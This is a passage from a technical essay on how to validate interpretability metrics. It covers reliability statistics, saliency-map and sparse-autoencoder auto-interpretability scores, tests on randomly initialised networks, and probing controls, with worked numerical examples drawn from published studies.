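None of these studies compares how language models and people use explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave both the same kind of simulation task. GPT-4 had answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers, and the person or model then had to predict its answer to a follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up question was whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

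The 28 human volunteers predicted 61.4 percent of answers correctly without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 percent with them, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two language model judges appeared to benefit far more, with accuracy rising by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, averaged over explanations from three models, including GPT-4. Anyone using either judge instead of the volunteers would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

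Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as an error, whereas the volunteers had to predict every time. In one condition, where GPT-4 had written the follow-up questions and explained its reasoning step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66.0 to 80.9 percent. But the share of questions it answered also rose, from 76.8 to 91.9 percent, and its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0 to 88.1 percent. If it had guessed on the rest with a 50 percent chance of being right, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 78 to 85 percent, about half the reported gain.

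Seven points is still more than the volunteers gained. They went from 46 to 47 percent on follow-up questions written by GPT-4, though they answered only a subset of them. The judges' averages also need some caution, because in a few conditions the published accuracy is higher than the share of questions the judge answered, which is impossible if refusals count as errors.

Agreement on individual questions is a more direct check. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as the volunteers about 60 percent of the time, with or without explanations, and GPT-4.1 did so about 57 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent. A newer model would not necessarily be a better stand-in for people, though both judges are old by the standards of late 2026. Before seeing any explanation, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, so it had less room to improve. If that pattern continues,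 the strongest models will make the same explanation look less useful, regardless of how much it helps people.

### When a language model can stand in for a reader

The evidence needed to substitute a language model for human readers depends on the claim. A developer who claims only that a label predicts when a feature fires can use the model as a measuring instrument. The developer must show that the score beats rules that don't use the explanation, falls sharply when the labels are shuffled, and comes from passages that include near misses. The developer doesn't have to show that the model reads as people do, because the claim isn't about people.

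A claim about understandability is a claim about people, so the developer needs to compare the language model with the group in question. A sensible design has both do the same task on a random sample of items, under the same rules about guessing. The developer can then check whether explanations help both to a similar degree, and whether the same explanations help both most. Suppose that explanation method A raises the model's accuracy by 20 points and loan officers' accuracy by 2, while method B raises them by 10 and 6. The model would be a poor substitute for loan officers even for choosing between the methods. If the model and the people agree on the sample, the developer can reasonably use the model for the thousands of items that people will never see. The developer would have to repeat the comparison for a different group, such as physicians, or for a different scoring model, since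 GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 gave such different estimates.

In some audits, a language model reads the labels itself rather than standing in for a human reader. An SAE with 131,000 features has too many labels for one person to read, so an auditor may have a model search them and pass on those that could relate to race. The developer can test the model's search directly on job applications, with the labels that the auditor will use. A good result would support relying on the search, but only a test with people like the auditor can show whether she understands the few dozen labels she receives.

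## Evidence from repeated measurement: reliability and agreement between metrics

Even if the scoring model in the hiring audit applies every label correctly, its scores depend on arbitrary choices, such as which passages the developer tested. The generalization step in Kane's chain assumes that these choices hardly matter. Researchers test this assumption by repeating the measurement under different conditions, and they call the consistency of the results reliability.

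### True scores and errors

The classical theory of psychological tests treats an observed score as the sum of two parts:

$$X=T+E$$

$T$ is the true score, the average over endless repetitions of the measurement, and $E$ is the error in this one. If a label's detection score would average 0.80 over all possible sets of passages and one set gives 0.86, the error is 0.06. The true score includes any constant bias, so it can be wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its true score is also two kilograms too high.

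The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much scores differ between features with how much one feature's score changes when someone measures it again:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the errors have one of 0.05. The variances are 0.0100 and 0.0025, so the ICC is 0.80. If the standard deviation of the errors rises to 0.20, the ICC falls to 0.20. The ICC also falls when the features are more alike. If the errors stay at 0.05 but the standard deviation of the true scores is only 0.02, the ICC is 0.14, even though each score is as precise as before. Estimates of the ICC can be negative when the features' average scores differ less than the variation between repeated scores of the same feature would produce by chance.

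Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges and corrects for luck:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose a metric compares two saliency methods on 100 images and ranks method A higher on 80 of them. The rankings for two random images would differ about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the metric ranked the methods at random, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.50, or 0.36. For alpha to reach 0.65, the metric would have to rank the same method higher on about nine images in ten.

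*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system or whether it complies with the law. These thresholds are conventions. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance.

Validity requires reliability because random error limits how well a score can predict anything else. If the errors are random, a score's correlation with another variable can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A label score with a reliability of 0.20 therefore can't correlate more than 0.45 with auditors' success, even if it would predict that success perfectly without the error.

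A reliable score can still be invalid. In tests of AI agents, software often simulates the customer. Caban points out that if the simulated customers misrepresent how speakers of African American Vernacular English talk, even judges who agree perfectly are assessing distorted conversations.

### Saliency metrics on 10,000 images

In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues applied these statistics to metrics for saliency maps, apparently the first time anyone had done so for explanation metrics. They trained a network to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, with 86 percent accuracy. They then made five maps for each of the 10,000 test images. Four came from saliency methods and the fifth from an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture without using the network.

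To calculate alpha, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the five maps by their scores. The highest alpha was 0.48, well below 0.65, the level under which researchers often consider judges unreliable. This was for the deletion metric AOPC when 100 pixels were removed, starting with the most relevant, and replaced with the average color. With random replacement colors, alpha for the same metric was only 0.22. Leaving out the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent across images than those of the real methods, lowered the two values to 0.37 and 0.13. Alpha for the correlation metric called "faithfulness" never exceeded 0.18.

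These values concern a single new image. The averages over all 10,000 images were very precise, so they can show which method does better on average for this network. But the ranking depended on the version of the metric. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, the best method was SHAP or gradient-times-input, depending on the replacement color. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition best and gradient-times-input last.

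They traced part of the reversal to the low relevance that edge-like maps give to large areas of uniform color. Replacing the pixels in these areas with the average color removes little information, so an edge detector can do well on this version of the metric without using any information about the network.

The correlations across images also suggest that something other than the quality of the maps affects the scores. A good map should have a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels are changed first and a low one when the least relevant are changed first, so the two scores should correlate negatively. They correlated positively for all five kinds of map, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A likely reason is that the network's confidence drops sharply on some images whichever pixels are changed. This fragility would add construct-irrelevant variance to both scores.

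Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one data set, and presented their results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, later found higher alpha values for a different kind of metric. They arranged photographs in two-by-two grids, with two from a target class such as "tabby cat", and measured how much of a saliency map's positive relevance fell on those two. For ResNet50, the ranking of saliency methods had an alpha of 0.88 on grids of cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on grids drawn from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For VGG11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.60.

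A high alpha on one network therefore doesn't show that the metric is reliable on another. Nor does it mean that different metrics agree, and Fresz and colleagues found that their metrics usually ranked the methods differently. They also pointed out that a method could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel on a cat, which would explain nothing. It would get that score on every image, so repeating the measurement would never reveal the problem.

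### Arbitrary choices in auto-interpretability scoring

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues published a similar study of auto-interpretability scores. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times larger. For roughly 250 features per experiment, they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the text collection: the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code
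- the random draw: five sets of ten passages, each drawn from the 100 on which the feature was most active
- the explaining model: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original label and three paraphrases

They calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity is high when the passages that activate a feature most are the ones that express the concept in its label. They also compared three SAE designs to see how much the design, which is the object of interest, matters. The table gives the percentage of variance from each source, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. The total excludes differences between individual features.

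| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Random draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explaining model | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording of the label | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Together, the four choices affect scores more than the SAE design does, for every metric on both models. Some percentages in the paper's main text differ from those in its table (59 instead of 50 for the random draw in simulation on Pythia, for example), but not by enough to change this result. A reader who compares the scores of two SAEs from different papers may mostly be comparing text collections and random draws.

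The result applies less to comparisons within one paper, where both SAEs can share the same texts and draws. In the averages Van der Ben and colleagues published for Apertus, a design called BatchTopK scored 0.700 on detection and one called Matryoshka scored 0.619. That gap is about 0.7 times the typical spread of the scores, which most researchers would call medium to large, though Van der Ben and colleagues describe all differences between designs on Apertus as small. On simulation, Matryoshka led by 0.675 to 0.508, so a developer could honestly report either design as more interpretable.

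The ICCs measure how well each score distinguishes one feature from another. Van der Ben and colleagues count values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.50 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
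| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly change when a label is reworded, which is good evidence that the scorer responds to the label's meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have inflated the agreement, but with paraphrases from GPT-4o-mini the ICCs on Pythia were still 0.80 and 0.87.

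The random draw reduced reliability far more. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the label barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation in simulation scores to the passages used for scoring. The small number of passages may be enough to explain this variation. Their published prompt asks for one prediction per passage, and if a correlation is computed from ten passages, it has a standard deviation of about 0.33 even when the predictions are unrelated to the feature.

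Small samples can't fully explain this, because the averages over all features also changed between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and chance errors in more than 200 features should largely cancel out. The five draws also had the same order by average score on Apertus. Perhaps each random seed picked the same positions in every feature's list of passages. A shift that affects all features equally doesn't change their ranking, but the ICC for draws counts it as error. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so the ranking was close to random.

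The lists of top-scoring features also varied between draws. Two sets of ten features picked at random from 239 would share 0.4 features on average. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores in one draw shared fewer than one feature, on average, with the top ten in another draw. For fuzzing, the overlap was about two. By contrast, the top ten by detection score before and after a paraphrase typically had nine in common. Which features researchers pick as "most interpretable" for closer study therefore depends heavily on the draw, even though the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

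The ICC for detection was low partly because the features' scores were so similar. Their standard deviation within a draw was only about 0.05, so even small errors could reorder them. Fuzzing scores averaged between about 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50, so this version of the test had little signal. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on fuzzing alone. That is sound advice for their procedure, but the stored fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia average 0.84, and results so close to chance don't show how reliable those scores are.

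The study also used only one layer of each language model and one scoring model, so its results don't show whether the developer's 0.90 would hold with another scoring model.

### When a different text collection changes the meaning

The large share of variance from text collections may not all be measurement error. A good score should not change with random draws or paraphrases, but van der Ben and colleagues point out that a feature may score well on web text and badly on computer code simply because it is specialized. They doubt that this explains all of the variance, because the top ten features by simulation score overlapped no more than expected by chance even between the Pile and C4, which are similar collections. However, that comparison may include the same sampling error as the random draws. Repeating the draws within each collection would help separate sampling error from the effect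 of the collection.

One of their Pythia features is an example of specialization. Its label was about bacterial species and infection on the Pile, but about computer viruses on computer code. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79 respectively, so both labels worked well on the texts they came from. An auditor who had only the first label would not expect the feature to fire on a discussion of malicious software.

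Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google had warned about this five years earlier in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, an older language model, by reading the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, it seemed to respond to historical events or sentences that begin with a date, and in novels, to people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

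Two annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for sets of random sentences. The annotators agreed on the patterns, but the patterns rarely carried over from one collection of sentences to another. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

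Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest an explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible sentences. The sentences that most activate a neuron within one collection often come from the same neighborhood, so they resemble each other even if the neuron doesn't represent what they have in common. A simple classifier using only BERT's activations could identify which collection most sentences came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. For the hiring audit, one of those collections should be job applications.

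### When explanation methods disagree

Reliability studies repeat a measurement with the same method, but people who use explanations at work often run several methods on one prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had received two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed about whether bankruptcy counted toward or against it.

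The data scientists cared most about which inputs an explanation ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the decision up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. If one method lists salary, debt, age, savings and rent, and another lists salary, debt, savings, job and region, the agreement is three out of five, or 0.6. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed, for many kinds of model.

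They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model approves loans to anyone with a high salary or large savings, and an applicant has both. A method that removes one input at a time gives salary and savings each an importance of zero, because the applicant would still get the loan with only one of them. A method that averages over all combinations of inputs gives each half the credit. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so a bank that reports "the importance of salary" has to say which one it measured.

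Agreement doesn't prove correctness either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training goal, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree about a model. This may help users who are confused by conflicting explanations. But once a model has been trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

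### Separating the construct from the method

Agreement between two metrics is stronger evidence of validity when their methods differ more. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability and validity as two regions of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two detection tests with different random passages is near the reliability end of this scale, and agreement between a detection test and an experiment with human auditors is near the validity end.

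They also observed that every score reflects both a trait and a method. In one example, schoolchildren rated each other's character. Their ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably depended more on general impressions of a child than on courtesy. A researcher who had only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

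To detect this, a researcher needs at least two traits and two methods. The following example applies the matrix to 200 feature labels, using invented numbers. The two traits are how accurately a label describes when the feature fires and how accurately it describes what the feature does to the model's output. In one method, a language model makes predictions from the label, and in the other, people do. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and the others are correlations across the 200 labels.

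| | Firing, language model | Effect, language model | Firing, people | Effect, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing, language model | (0.85) | | | |
| Effect, language model | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Firing, people | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.70) | |
| Effect, people | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske would look first at the correlations between different methods for the same trait, here 0.35 and 0.30. These should be clearly above zero, and they should exceed the correlations that share neither trait nor method, here 0.25 and 0.20. The invented scores pass both tests, the second only narrowly. But the correlations for the same trait should ideally also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method, and here those are 0.70 and 0.45. The identity of the reader affects the scores more than the trait does. (A further condition, that the traits show the same pattern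 of correlations whichever method measures them, needs more than two traits.)

A developer who had used only the language model would have seen reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80 for two interpretability metrics and a correlation of 0.70 between them, and might have reported that the metrics confirmed each other. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash produced all four scores, so even close agreement between them could have come from using the same model.

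Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods disagree: both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The last would fit Lipton's suspicion that "interpretability" covers several properties. Showing that a trait is distinct is harder than showing that methods agree. Two clearly different methods are enough to make a minimal case for agreement, but a researcher can only show that a score differs from the rivals tested, such as word frequency or label length, not from every possible one.

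Psychologists have since developed statistical models for such matrices. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to reach a solution and that experts disagree on which to use. It proposes returning to Campbell and Fiske's guidelines after correcting the correlations for measurement error. An interpretability researcher with a table of four scores can make the original comparisons by eye.

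### What more data would cure

More data reduces random error. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of an average of $n$ measurements when one measurement has reliability $\rho$:

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18 across random draws, so averaging 14 draws would raise it to about 0.75. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching the same level would take about 40 draws. Repeating the test that many times for 131,000 features would take a lot of computation, but it would be practical for an auditor who relies on a few dozen labels. Rare features also need a larger text collection. On Apertus, 244 features fired at least once in the 10,000 passages from the Pile, but only 130 fired in ten or more passages.

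Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that any team can run before comparing SAE designs. The team repeats the scoring with new draws and treats the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.50 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They describe passing this check as a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity. The condition is modest, because a score with an ICC of 0.50 can correlate at most 0.71 with anything an auditor cares about.

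A larger sample from the wrong population doesn't help. A million passages from the web would give a very precise estimate of how a label performs on the web, but the auditor needs to know how it performs on job applications. More images would not have reconciled the two versions of AOPC either, because both averages were already precise and still ranked the methods in opposite orders. In the invented matrix, perfect reliability would raise the correlation between the language model's and the people's scores for firing only from 0.35 to about 0.45. The rest of the disagreement comes from the methods. Repetition also doesn't remove faults in the procedure, such as using inactive passages that include no near misses.

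## Evidence from random networks and planted features

Chemists test instruments on samples whose contents they already know, which can reveal errors that repeated measurements can't. A lead detector should read zero on pure water and the correct dose on water containing a measured amount of lead. Interpretability researchers can run both kinds of check. For the first, they use a null model, a deliberately meaningless comparison such as a network with random weights. A valid metric should give it a low score. For the second, they use a planted truth, a feature or mechanism they build in themselves so that they know the correct explanation in advance. A valid metric should score that explanation above the wrong ones.

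In the hiring audit, these checks mainly concern the theory-based step, the inference that each feature represents a concept the screening model uses. A detection score could be high and perfectly repeatable even if the model had learned nothing.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a second network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. For example, if explanations of CT scans didn't change after a network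 was retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, they couldn't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The gradient map, which shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back from the output to the pixels, gave nearly the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

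With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map. The outline remains because these methods roughly multiply each pixel's value by a gradient. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Trained gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.6 give a map of 0, 0, 0.8 and −0.6, and random gradients of −0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.9 give 0, 0, −0.3 and 0.9. Both maps highlight the same two pixels, so a viewer judging by eye could easily accept the random one.

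Researchers can use randomized networks to test metrics as well as methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tracked two metrics as more of a network's layers became random. Infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input, rose sharply from the second or third layer onward. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, hardly changed. Max-sensitivity may still be a good measure of a map's stability, but it can't show whether the map reflects anything the network learned.

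The result of a randomization test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these pictures, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from its maps for a random one. The images probably matter because a photograph of a single bird gives a map little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. When a map doesn't change after randomization, the method may be ignoring the network, or the images may be too simple to reveal a difference.

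### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy suggests that the network represents parts of speech, but the probe could have learned to assign them during its own training. To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might always get tag 12 and "run" tag 31. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

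The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize nearly anything, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

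Low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious, as Barez and colleagues point out. It doesn't prove that the network lacks the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The control task's random tags depend only on the word's identity, which a network's activations may encode very well. The paper's own probing method reached 74.48 percent accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

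A control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). The average margin was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain the probes' performance.

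### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave auto-interpretability scores a similar test. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its initial random weights
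- a model with new random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token appears

They trained SAEs on the activations of each version, picked 100 random features per SAE, and had Llama-3.1-70B write and score the explanations. They mainly reported fuzzing scores, measured as AUROC. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Trained and random versions also scored similarly on detection, which gives the scorer no marked tokens to count.

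In the noise control, the scores collapsed when a token no longer had a consistent representation, so they do respond to whether a feature has a describable pattern. The overlap was also weaker in the smallest models, where features from random networks scored noticeably lower than those from trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that the scores clearly separated trained from random models with a single layer. The study used only 100 features per SAE and repeated runs with different random seeds only for the smallest model, so it could have missed modest differences in the larger ones.

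A random network can have features with good labels because of the structure of its input. Suppose that an activation $x$ combines a few active ingredients out of many, so that $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the ingredients and is mostly zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

which is a new combination of the same ingredients. The random weights change how each ingredient looks but not when it is present. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "papers" in texts about sandpaper, vehicle documents and essays. Its explanation named the right word. Heap and colleagues also found, in small artificial examples, that random networks may make activations sparser than the input was, but they left open which effect produced their main result.

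They had expected features of trained models to be more abstract, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, measured over the texts that activate the feature most. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to later ones. In random models it stayed low, because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

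Entropy separated trained from random networks where the auto-interpretability scores did not. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, since the noise control had the highest entropy, and its features fired on many tokens for no describable reason. The distinctive features of trained models had both high entropy and high scores. They are hard to detect in an average score because it also includes thousands of single-word features.

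### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction, the pattern that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. In one baseline the decoder was random and fixed throughout training, and in another the encoder was. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move during training, but only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

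GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features per SAE and used them to sort 100 passages for each feature, half of which activated the feature. For the BatchTopK design, trained on Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures). The table shows three other measures for the same design and model.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Causal editing |
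|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces. The next column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature most relevant to a concept, such as a profession or a language. Causal editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

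Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their summary, they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on finding concepts, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But many of the gaps are small, and a researcher who saw only 0.87 or 0.73 would have had no reason to suspect that the autoencoder was partly random.

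Which part of the SAE is random also matters. Auto-interpretability scores depend on when a feature fires, and the soft-frozen SAE learns that freely because only its decoder is constrained. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the stricter null model for these scores. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, and the metric did distinguish its features from trained ones.

The soft-frozen directions may also be less random than their name suggests. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given concept. Training could raise that to about 0.6 within the constraint by pointing the perpendicular component toward the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept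 has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more to any starting direction, but this leaves partial alignment possible. Their stricter test supports them better. It required a similarity of at least 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to about 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only from 0.72 to 0.68.

### Flexible maps and untrained networks

Interchange interventions seem better protected against this problem, because they test causes. The example of the carried digit assumed that one component holds the variable, but networks often spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. They exchange those coordinates between two runs and translate the result back:

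$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_1),\phi(h_2))\big)$$

Here $h_1$ holds the activations from the original input, $h_2$ those from the second input, and $h'$ the altered activations that the rest of the network receives. Training adjusts the map until the swaps produce the answers that the researcher's algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, this procedure can succeed for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, as it is for text, that every input produces distinct activations in every layer, that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough units to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, the map can work like a lookup table that identifies the two inputs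 from their activations and supplies new activations that make the network give the predicted answer. The map then produces the algorithm's result, and the network only turns it into an output.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a map, which the proof doesn't establish. They used the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm contains one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100 percent in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These networks could not do the task, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. In a small untrained network for comparing pairs of inputs, accuracy with the most flexible map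 exceeded 80 percent.

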